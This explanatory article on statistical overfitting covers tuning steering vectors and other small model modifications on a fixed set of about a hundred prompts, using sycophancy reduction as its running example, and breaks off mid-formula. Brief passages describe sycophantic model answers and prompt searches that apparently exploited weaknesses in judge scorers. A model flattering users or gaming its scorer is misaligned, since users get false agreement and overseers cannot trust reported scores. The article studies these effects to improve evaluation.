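# Overfitting when a model modification is tuned against a fixed set of evaluation prompts

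## What is tuned, what is measured and what counts as an unseen prompt

Overfitting occurs when a fit follows chance features of one set of data and therefore does worse on the next. The term usually describes training, where an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, but it also applies when a researcher modifies a finished language model in a way that leaves only a handful of numbers to set. The researcher tries many values of those numbers on a fixed list of about a hundred prompts, keeps the values that score best, and reports that score. How well the score would hold on other prompts depends on what the researcher tuned, what the score measures, and which other prompts are used.

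### Activations, weights and the few numbers left open

A language model continues a text, called the prompt. Nearly all current models are transformers, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes in five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens and applies non-linear functions. A final stage converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

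A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it runs, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed afterwards. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in Braun's experiments, has about seven billion weights and 32 layers, and it passes 4,096 activations per token from one layer to the next.

A model modification is a change to the weights, the activations or the instructions, meant to alter behaviour. Some modifications leave only a few numbers for a search to vary, the intervention parameters. The steering vector is the most familiar of these. In the standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, a researcher collects a few hundred questions and runs each through the model twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that lacks it. The average difference between the two sets of activations at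 one layer is the vector $v$. Afterwards the researcher adds it to the activations $h$ at that layer every time the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ and the choice of layer remain open.

A directional edit is more selective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compute how far each token's activation lies along a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. One of their methods raises values below a threshold to a target, and another reflects them across the threshold. Both leave activations above the threshold unchanged.

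Model merging combines the weights of a base model with those of one or more fine-tuned copies. If the base model has weights $W_0$ and a fine-tuned copy has weights $W_1$, the merged model has weights $W_0 + \lambda(W_1 - W_0)$, where the mixing weight $\lambda$ is tuned. Merging three fine-tuned copies into the base model means tuning three mixing weights.

Very small adapters also change weights. The usual adapter, LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, which still means millions of trainable numbers in a seven-billion-weight model. TinyLoRA, which *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduced, goes down to a single one. It does so by fixing almost everything in advance:

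$$W_{\text{new}} = W + A\,(c_1 R_1 + c_2 R_2 + \dots + c_u R_u)\,B$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are computed once from the weight matrix $W$, the $R_i$ are fixed random matrices, and only the $u$ coefficients $c_i$ are tuned. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use the same coefficients across the whole network and search over them with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to propose the next values to try.

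In all four cases, the few tuned numbers depend on something much larger. For example, the steering vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat consists of 4,096 numbers. A search over layer and strength has only two intervention parameters because someone has already set those 4,096, and it matters a good deal which prompts they used to set them.

### A running example: two hundred trials on a hundred prompts

Sycophancy, in the definition of Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, is the tendency of a language model to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. Suppose a small team wants less of it. They have derived a steering vector from one collection of questions and now have to settle how to apply it. Their intervention parameters are these:

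- the first layer that receives the vector
- the number of consecutive layers that receive it
- the strength
- the token of the answer at which steering starts
- the rate at which the strength fades as the answer gets longer

A configuration is one choice of all five values. The team has 100 tuning prompts, drawn from a pool of several thousand in the same style. In each, a user states a mistaken belief and invites agreement, as in "I'm pretty sure sound travels faster through air than through water. That's right, isn't it?" An answer that agrees with the mistaken belief counts as sycophantic. A trial consists of scoring one configuration on all 100 tuning prompts. The team runs 200 trials in an adaptive search, where earlier scores influence which configuration comes next. The unmodified model gives sycophantic answers to 60 of the 100 prompts, and the winning configuration reduces that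 number to 40.

These figures are invented, but their scale is not far from practice. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat steering as a search over every layer and nine strengths, limited to 50 trials. The published experiment most similar to the example is in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, where Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) fix the layer and vary only the strength, over nine values including zero. They measured a starting rate of 59.7% on Gemma 2 27B.

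Counting sycophantic answers is not enough, because a broken model can score well. A model that produced only gibberish would never agree with anyone, so its rate in the example would be zero. Something similar happens in the experiment by Kelkar and colleagues, where the model must choose between two options, one of which matches the user's opinion. A model that steering has broken picks the matching option about half the time. The second model they tested, Qwen 3 32B, started at 84%, so breaking it would have looked like a 34-point drop in sycophancy.

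So the team adds a penalty for drift, the amount by which the modification changes the model's behaviour on prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy, such as converting cups to grams or summarising a paragraph about tides. The search minimises

$$J(\theta) = S(\theta) + \beta\, D(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the configuration, $S$ the share of sycophantic answers, $D$ the drift and $\beta$ a weight that the team sets before the search. For $D$ they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the next-token probabilities of the original model ($P$) and of the modified one ($Q$), averaged over the unrelated prompts:

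$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence measures how poorly the modified model's probabilities predict the original model's output. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the original model gives "Paris" a 90% probability after "The capital of France is" and the modified model gives it 80%, the divergence is about 0.04, counting all other tokens as one group. If the modified model gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.37.

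Published work guards against damage in less uniform ways. Herbster and colleagues accept only configurations that keep at least 90% of the normal coherence score, and they separately compute how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, a measure closely related to KL divergence. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) limits the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers are neither sycophantic nor the opposite. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) discards any strength that fails a fluency filter, which left eight layers with no usable strength for one behaviour on a Llama model. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) tunes the steering of a speech-recognition model on recordings without speech while monitoring the error rate on ordinary speech.

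### Deriving, tuning, testing

Such a project uses some prompts to derive the vector, some to tune its settings, and some to test the result. Kelkar and colleagues separate these groups more carefully than most. They derive their sycophancy vector from about 2,000 answer pairs on politics and language research. They then tune the vector's strength on half of a set of 300 philosophy questions and test it on the other half, noting that choosing the strength on the test data "would inflate the results".

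There was still a little leakage between the tuning and test questions, because the researchers repeated the split with several random seeds and chose the strength that won most often across the tuning halves. They report in a footnote that between 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions in each test seed had also appeared in some other seed's tuning half. They have not measured the effect, but it is probably small because they tuned one parameter with eight non-zero values to choose from.

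The more common mistake is to choose a vector's layer and strength using the test prompts. A researcher sets these prompts aside and derives the vector without them, but then tries every layer on them and reports the best result, which makes them tuning prompts. Herbster and colleagues seem to have done this. They derive each direction from 50 training scenarios and hold back 112 test scenarios for honesty and 40 test prompts for compassion. They then try all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B with five to seven strengths per method, and choose the best combinations of layer and strength by scores that, as far as the paper describes, come from those same test prompts. Their defence is that the differences between layers are large compared with the noise. That is convincing for the main finding, that honesty under a malicious instruction rises from 24 to as much as 77 on a 100-point scale, but much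 less convincing for the ranking of two methods that score 75 and 77.

Other papers distinguish explicitly between tuning on the test set and tuning on separate data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) calls choosing the strength on the test set an "oracle" and compares it with using the strength that worked best on the training set. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) repeats its central comparison over five random splits, choosing both layers and the strength on validation questions and scoring on separate ones. Its preferred ways of building a vector still beat the baseline, by 0.20 to 0.41 in success rate depending on the model and the method. This is good evidence about which method is better, but it doesn't show how far each method's score fell between the two sets of questions.

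In most cases, a prompt is a tuning prompt if a different result on it could have led to a different final configuration, whatever its file is called. By this rule, the cups-and-grams prompts in the running example are also tuning prompts, because the drift penalty guides the search. Held-out prompts play no part in building, tuning or choosing the modification. It can be tempting to do without them because good prompts are scarce. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a sweep for each task as the standard solution in the field, and recommends a very small validation set when computing time is limited.

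### Three meanings of "unseen"

Suppose the team does keep some prompts back. What those prompts can show depends on where they come from.

In the narrowest sense, an unseen prompt is a new prompt from the same source. In the example, that means another prompt from the pool that supplied the hundred, with the same style of mistaken belief and the same kind of invitation to agree. The generalisation gap is the difference between the score on the tuning prompts and the expected score on new prompts from that source. If the winning configuration gives sycophantic answers to 40% of the tuning prompts and would give them to 47% of the whole pool, the gap is seven points. Kelkar and colleagues measure this kind of generalisation with the test half in their experiment, and Braun measures it with 500 test prompts from the same dataset as the 250 he uses to derive each vector.

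In a wider sense, unseen prompts include the same requests in other words, or prompts that somebody else wrote to test the same behaviour. Scores can differ considerably between sources. Yang and colleagues ran one unsteered model, the final version of OLMo 3 7B, on three sycophancy benchmarks. It abandoned a correct answer 67.9% of the time when the user pushed back, sided with the user's stated opinion 93.5% of the time, and scored 86.8% on a benchmark of flattery and evasion in response to requests for personal advice. Much of the spread must come from the different definitions of sycophancy, but a team that tunes on one of these benchmarks and announces "less sycophancy" invites readers to assume an improvement on all of them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses another definition, counting only cases in which the first answer was right and turned wrong after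 the user objected.

Braun, summarising work by Tan and colleagues, reports that steering vectors often carry over poorly even to minor rephrasings. Some projects deliberately test on prompts from a different source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tunes its strengths on 30 synthetic examples, such as a demand for capital letters that conflicts with a request for lower case, and tests on two separate benchmarks. Kulkarni and colleagues train on two collections of maths problems and report four other maths benchmarks as "out-of-distribution". Those four also fit this wider meaning, since the task is still to solve a maths problem with a checkable answer.

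In the widest sense, an unseen prompt comes from a different task altogether. Herbster and colleagues derived their honesty direction from scenarios in which the model has to admit a mistake, then applied it to models playing the deception game *Among Us*. Steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with the other. The sycophancy vector might instead transfer where it shouldn't, making the model contradict users who are right. Kelkar and colleagues checked for this with eight true and eight false claims, and two of their alternative vectors left all sixteen answers correct. This is reassuring, but sixteen questions is a small sample.

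Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the tuning prompts and the prompts the model receives later. It covers both of the wider meanings of "unseen prompt", and adding a hundred more tuning prompts from the same source does little to protect against it.

### The dispute over five numbers

Whether the team should worry about the narrowest kind of gap is a question on which two reasonable intuitions collide.

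According to one of them, five numbers cannot memorise a hundred prompts. Memorising would require getting each prompt right separately, but the parameters are the same for every prompt, so increasing the strength to fix prompt 17 also affects the other 99. If each parameter has ten possible values, there are 100,000 configurations, while a hundred right-or-wrong marks can form about $10^{30}$ patterns, so almost none of those patterns can be produced. Braun explains that, in general, a flexible family of changes can fit limited data closely and then fail elsewhere, whereas a simple family avoids that but may be too crude for the job. He thinks unreliable steering vectors are too crude. On this view, the team should expect the vector to do too little everywhere, and can more or less trust the 40%.

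The opposing intuition is that a transformer is too non-linear for the number of tuned parameters to show how much a modification can overfit. The added vector passes through all the remaining layers, whose effect on it depends on the prompt, and a tiny shift in the final probabilities can change which token the model outputs. A slightly larger strength may therefore change the answers to prompts 3, 41 and 88 but not to neighbouring prompts. Some evidence supports this view. Robertson and colleagues found that the score changes smoothly with layer and strength for some behaviours, but for others it has narrow peaks where a small change in either causes a steep drop. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues saw many prompts respond in the opposite direction to the one intended. If adjusting one parameter can produce many patterns of success and failure, adjusting five might produce enough to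 fit the quirks of a hundred prompts.

Both arguments are about capacity, the number of different patterns of success and failure that a family of configurations can produce. Some people infer a low capacity from the small number of parameters, while others argue that non-linearity makes this inference invalid. Knowing the capacity would not settle whether the 40% is accurate, because reporting the best of 200 noisy scores can overstate the result even if the search memorises nothing.

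## What a score on one hundred prompts says about one configuration

A score on 100 prompts is noisy even if nobody searched for the configuration. Suppose the team had fixed all five settings before seeing any results, and the modified model then gave sycophantic answers to 40 of the 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts from the same pool, the count might have been 35 or 46. A short calculation gives the likely size of these swings if the prompts are independent draws from the pool and the scorer makes no mistakes, though in practice both assumptions often fail.

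### The standard error and the interval around a score

Let $p$ be the share of the whole pool on which the modified model would answer sycophantically, and score each prompt 1 or 0. A single score lies $1-p$ above its mean with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, and averaging $n$ scores divides the variance of their sum by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one:

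$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a configuration's true rate is 10%, the rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true rate is 40%, the standard error is 4.9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

The usual 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated using the observed share in place of the unknown $p$. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for benchmarks with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests it on small benchmarks by simulating evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained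 the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all rates, and the shortfall is much larger near zero, where a successful modification should end up. If the true rate is 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 prompts produce no sycophantic answers ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). In those samples the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

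The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from the observed share. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed share. When 2 of 100 answers are sycophantic, the upper end of the interval is 7%. At a true rate of 7%, the standard error would be about 2.55 points, so the observed 2% would lie 1.96 standard errors below the true rate.

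| Sycophantic answers in 100 | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 40 | 30.4% to 49.6% | 30.9% to 49.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and then updates on the counts. They advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, because it can only resample zeros when the data contain no failures. The choice of method matters a lot for a score of 2 out of 100 but hardly at all for the team's 40 out of 100.

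If a configuration has no failures on 100 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At a true rate of $p$, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The slightly stricter two-sided Wilson calculation gives a limit of 3.7%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the first bound to safety tests and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate at the same standard takes 299 clean prompts. Kaur also defends modest benchmarks, because a clean result is strong evidence against a common failure. It is only weak evidence against a rare one. If a failure occurs on one prompt in a thousand, about 90% of samples of 100 prompts will miss it.

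### The modified and the original model on the same prompts

The team cares more about the drop from 60% to 40% than about the 40% itself. Both models answered the same hundred prompts, so some of the luck in which prompts were chosen cancels out. If the set happens to include unusually tempting prompts, both rates go up.

A smaller effect shows the benefit better. Suppose a gentler configuration, also fixed in advance, reduces the number of sycophantic answers from 60 to 52:

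| | Modified: sycophantic | Modified: not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: sycophantic** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Original: not sycophantic** | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

An analysis that treats the two rates as independent adds their variances. The standard error of the 8-point drop is then 7.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from a 6-point rise to a 22-point drop. The paired analysis looks only at the 12 prompts on which the outcome changed. With $b = 10$ improvements and $c = 2$ deteriorations,

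$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

and the interval runs from a drop of about 1 point to one of about 15. Since 12 changes are too few to trust a bell curve, an exact version of McNemar's test is safer. If the modification made no difference on average, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 coin tosses is 1.9%, or 3.9% if equally lopsided results in the other direction count too.

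The two totals alone don't show how many prompts improved and how many got worse. Totals of 60 and 52 could come from 30 improvements and 22 deteriorations, and a split at least that favourable occurs by chance about one time in six. A paper that reports only the two rates therefore omits these counts, which are the most important evidence for the comparison.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the exact test to check whether compressing a model has harmed it. They calculate that if both versions are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, they could attribute a 0.79-point accuracy loss on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, measured over several benchmarks, to real degradation ($p \approx 0.00002$). They also note that rounding errors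 flip scores on individual questions even when the model hasn't changed in any way that should matter. The evidence for an effect is therefore the imbalance between improvements and deteriorations, not the number of changed answers.

Pairing helps more when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than a formula for independent samples. (Kotawala attributes that formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is a paired one.) A modified model usually resembles its original more than two leaderboard models resemble each other, so the team could see a larger reduction.

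The same calculation works for graded scores, using the standard deviation of the differences instead of the counts. Herbster and colleagues found a 2-point gap in honesty between two of the methods they compared, using 112 scenarios. If the per-scenario differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an invented but plausible figure, the standard error of that gap would be 1.9 points.

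### Prompts that share a topic

Suppose the hundred tuning prompts cover only 20 topics, with five prompts on each. The five prompts about the speed of sound all contain the same mistaken belief, worded slightly differently. A model that agrees with one will probably agree with the others, so the fifth prompt adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this overlap. It is the correlation between the scores of two prompts on the same topic: 0 if the topic makes no difference, 1 if all five always get the same score. When scores are correlated, the variance of their sum includes a covariance for every pair. Each prompt shares its topic with $m - 1$ others, and each of those pairs contributes $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so the variance of the average becomes

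$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. With five prompts per topic and a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.2, so the hundred prompts provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error of the team's 40% rises from 4.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

The 0.3 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template with different names and numbers, but a median of only 0.034 between coding tasks from the same software repository. Qiu also drew many sets of 100 maths problems and scored a small model on each. When all 100 problems came from different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 20 templates of five problems each, the standard deviation was 6.6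 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool only 69% of the time. The difference is somewhat larger than the formula predicts because each draw of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made the scores unusually stable.

Miller calculated that the error was three times the naive figure on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test, RACE-H. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) derives about 45 questions from each of its industrial maintenance rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9, so the benchmark has roughly 130 effective questions and its margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

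Clustering can also undo some of the benefit of pairing, since a modification may work on whole topics and fail on others. Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions. Four of the gaps were too small for a benchmark of that size to detect reliably. Allowing for clustering by subject raised that number to six.

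Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which estimates the extra covariance from the scores, but that estimate is unreliable when there are few clusters. In Qiu's experiment, a related method that resamples whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% of the time with ten. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model with an explicit term for the clusters stayed accurate at small sample sizes. For 20 topics, the correction is imperfect but much better than none. If the team's pool of several thousand prompts covers at least 100 topics, an easier solution is available, because the team can take one prompt from each of 100 topics.

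### Several answers to the same prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a sycophantic answer on one run and a blunt one on the next. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a sycophantic answer to prompt $i$. If the team samples $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and averages them, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{K}\right]$$

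The left-hand term comes from the choice of prompts, so repeated runs don't reduce it. The right-hand term comes from randomness in sampling tokens and shrinks as $K$ grows. With one answer per prompt, the two terms add up to the simple formula, $p(1-p)/n$, which therefore already includes the noise from sampling tokens.

Miller works through a case in which the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On 100 prompts, the standard error is then 5.0 points with one answer per prompt and 3.4 points with five. More answers to the same 100 prompts can never bring it below 2.9 points. If the 500 answers came from 500 different prompts instead, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

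A common error is to count repeated answers as new prompts, which in this case would mean reporting 2.2 points instead of the correct 3.4. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times per model. According to its documentation, treating the 6,750 runs as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 5.5, because the runs for a given scenario were almost identical. Another mistake is to run the whole evaluation several times and report how much the totals vary, which measures only the decoding noise.

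Miller advises against reducing random variation in the score by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, unless people will use the model that way. In the case with evenly spread $p_i$, every $p_i$ below one half becomes 0 and every other one becomes 1, which triples the variance between prompts. The total variance then equals the total with one random answer per prompt. Kübler and colleagues note that output can still vary at a temperature of zero, because the answer can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time.

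Repeated runs help more when the comparison is paired. Pairing cancels the difficulty that both models share, but it can't cancel decoding noise, because each model's answers are sampled independently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that decoding noise was usually the larger after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

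Wang's data come from different models and stages of training. Steering may produce more noise between prompts than Wang's data show, because prompts respond to it so unevenly. A pilot with five answers to each of 20 prompts would give the team a rough idea of whether the noise between prompts is larger than the noise between answers to the same prompt.

### A scorer that makes mistakes

Unlike the errors described so far, a scoring error may not shrink as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the team scores answers with a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "you're right". The rule misses an answer that begins "Yes, exactly" and wrongly flags one that begins "You're right to wonder, but". A judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each answer, makes subtler mistakes of the same two kinds.

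Two rates describe them. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of sycophantic answers that the scorer flags, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of other answers that it correctly lets pass. If the true rate of sycophancy is $\theta$, the expected measured rate is

$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the scoring method has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a true rate of 60% appears as 52% and a true rate of 40% as 38%, so a real drop of 20 points appears as 14. Using ten thousand prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

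The problem is worse if the rule's error rates depend on the configuration. For example, steering might teach the model to say "that matches what most people find" where it used to say "you're right". The model would still agree with 60% of the mistaken beliefs, but the rule's sensitivity would fall to 45% and the measured rate to 31%. A search that minimises the measured rate would then select this configuration, which changed only the wording, over the one that actually reduced sycophancy to 40%.

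Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. In mathematics, the true gap between the models was 0.3 points, but the judge's grades showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. In biology, the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09) and moderately good on Qwen's (0.38). An original model and its steered version probably differ less than these two models. Still, a sycophancy vector changes the phrasing that a judge of sycophancy relies on, so the team cannot assume that the judge's error rates stay the same.

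There is a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers, estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from those labels, and solving the formula for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

With the rates above, the correction turns a measured 38% back into 40%. It also widens the interval, because dividing by 0.7 multiplies the standard error by about 1.4, even before allowing for errors in $q_1$ and $q_0$. Fiedler also shows that using one model's error rates to correct another can give a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The team would therefore need human labels for answers from both the original and the modified model.

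Asking the judge to rate the same answer again adds little information, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated that sets of ten ratings a model gave to the same answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the instructions of an agent that writes reports with citations, scoring it largely with imperfect judge models. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used to choose the instructions, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics. They attribute the difference between the gains mainly to choosing among candidates on a few noisily scored tasks.

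To see what the scorer contributed, they repeated the search with altered scorers and re-scored every winner with the original scorer on 120 new tasks. The gap between the gain under the search's own scorer and the gain on re-scoring was largest with the weakest scorers. This suggests that the searches exploited weaknesses in the scorers, but the evidence isn't clean, because the tasks changed along with the scorer and each version had only two searches. Part of the improvement was certainly more than a quirk of the judge, because it persisted when a judge from a different model family graded the answers.

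## How keeping the best of many trials inflates the score

The error bars so far apply to a configuration that the team fixed before seeing any scores. In the running example, the team kept the best of 200 trials, and which trial scored best depends partly on luck. Among configurations of similar quality, the winner is usually one that happens to suit these hundred prompts, so its score tends to get worse on new ones. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

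### The best of 200 equal configurations

Suppose all 200 configurations have a true failure rate of 10%, and each one's failures are independent of the others'. Let $X$ be the number of prompts out of 100 on which a single configuration fails. The best of $N$ configurations has at least $k$ failures only if all $N$ of them do, which happens with probability $P(X \ge k)^N$. Adding up these probabilities gives the winner's expected number of failures:

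$$E[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=1}^{100} P(X \ge k)^N$$

The sum is 4.8 for 20 configurations and 2.8 for 200. A single configuration has a 0.8% chance of failing on three prompts or fewer, but with 200 configurations there is a 79% chance that at least one does. The table also covers other values of $N$ and a second case in which every configuration has the unmodified model's sycophancy rate of 60%.

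| Independent configurations | Best count in 100 if all truly fail on 10% | Best count in 100 if all truly fail on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 54 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 51 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 49 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 44 |

An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this selection. If 200 configurations each have a true failure rate of 10% and are scored on 100 prompts, the best one fails on four prompts or fewer in 99% of searches. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 failures in 100 ends at 9.8%, below the true rate, and the intervals for lower counts end even further below it.

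Most of the inflation comes from the early trials. In the 10% case, 20 trials produce 5.2 of the 7.2 points that 200 trials produce. A few unrecorded trials therefore add little inflation if a team reports 200, but a lot if it claims not to have searched. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who try different ways of preparing their data often don't realise that this is tuning, so they don't account for it in their evaluation. Trying five ways of deriving a steering vector and keeping the best also counts as five trials.

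Luck alone could account for about 14 of the 20 points by which the team's winning configuration beats the unmodified model, according to the table's last column. This estimate assumes the 200 configurations are independent and equally good, and neither assumption is realistic.

### Trials that share their luck

Two configurations that differ only in strength, at 1.00 and 1.05, add almost the same vector to the activations. On all but a few prompts, the difference is too small to change the model's answer, so both configurations succeed or both fail. Even configurations that are further apart tend to fail on the same prompts, because some prompts elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly than others.

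In the extreme case, the 200 trials are 20 groups of ten identical configurations. The best trial would then have 4.8 failures on average instead of 2.8, because the nine copies in each group add nothing.

For a more realistic case, let $\rho$ be the correlation between two configurations' results on the same prompt, and suppose it is the same for every pair. As in the paired comparison of two models, the luck that all configurations share cancels out of the ranking. Only a configuration's own luck can make it win, and the standard deviation of that part is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the usual standard error. The expected inflation is approximately

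$$e_N \cdot \mathrm{SE} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.75 for 200. At a failure rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.8, two configurations disagree on about ten prompts in a hundred. The inflation from 200 trials then falls from 13.5 points to 6, which is what five or six independent trials would produce. The shared luck still makes the score uncertain, but it doesn't push it in a flattering direction.

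The same mechanism is one explanation for why public benchmarks last. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that image classifiers give such similar answers that researchers can reuse a test set for longer than they would expect from the number of models.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect within single searches by training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations of the training settings, then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. Picking on the test set gained nothing in 41% of runs on one image task and 48% on the other, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection dataset, that happened in only 13% of runs.

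The average gain in test accuracy was at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and between 1.0 and 1.6 points on MRPC, depending on the model. When Fregonara and colleagues re-scored the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 other images, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from noise. They consider the effect mild because it is usually smaller than the variation between runs. This standard is lenient because averaging over many runs removes random variation but not a bias.

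Their better argument is that tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount and hardly changed the ranking. That argument holds when all competitors have had the same number of trials. In the running example, the modified model has had 200 trials and the unmodified model has had one, so the inflation doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

They also warn that their random search is a weak test. Once the prompts are fixed, the chance error in a configuration's score depends on its settings, and neighbouring configurations have similar errors. An adaptive search that keeps returning to promising settings may therefore favour settings that scored well only by chance.

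### Real differences between configurations

If one configuration is truly 30 points better than all the others, it wins whether random variation raises or lowers its score, so its score is not inflated on average. Selection bias is largest when the candidates are so similar that chance determines which one wins.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose the true rates of the 200 configurations follow a bell curve with variance $V_{\text{true}}$, and each configuration's own luck adds variance $V_{\text{luck}}$. The expected inflation is then

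$$\text{(winner's lead over the average trial)} \times \frac{V_{\text{luck}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{luck}}}$$

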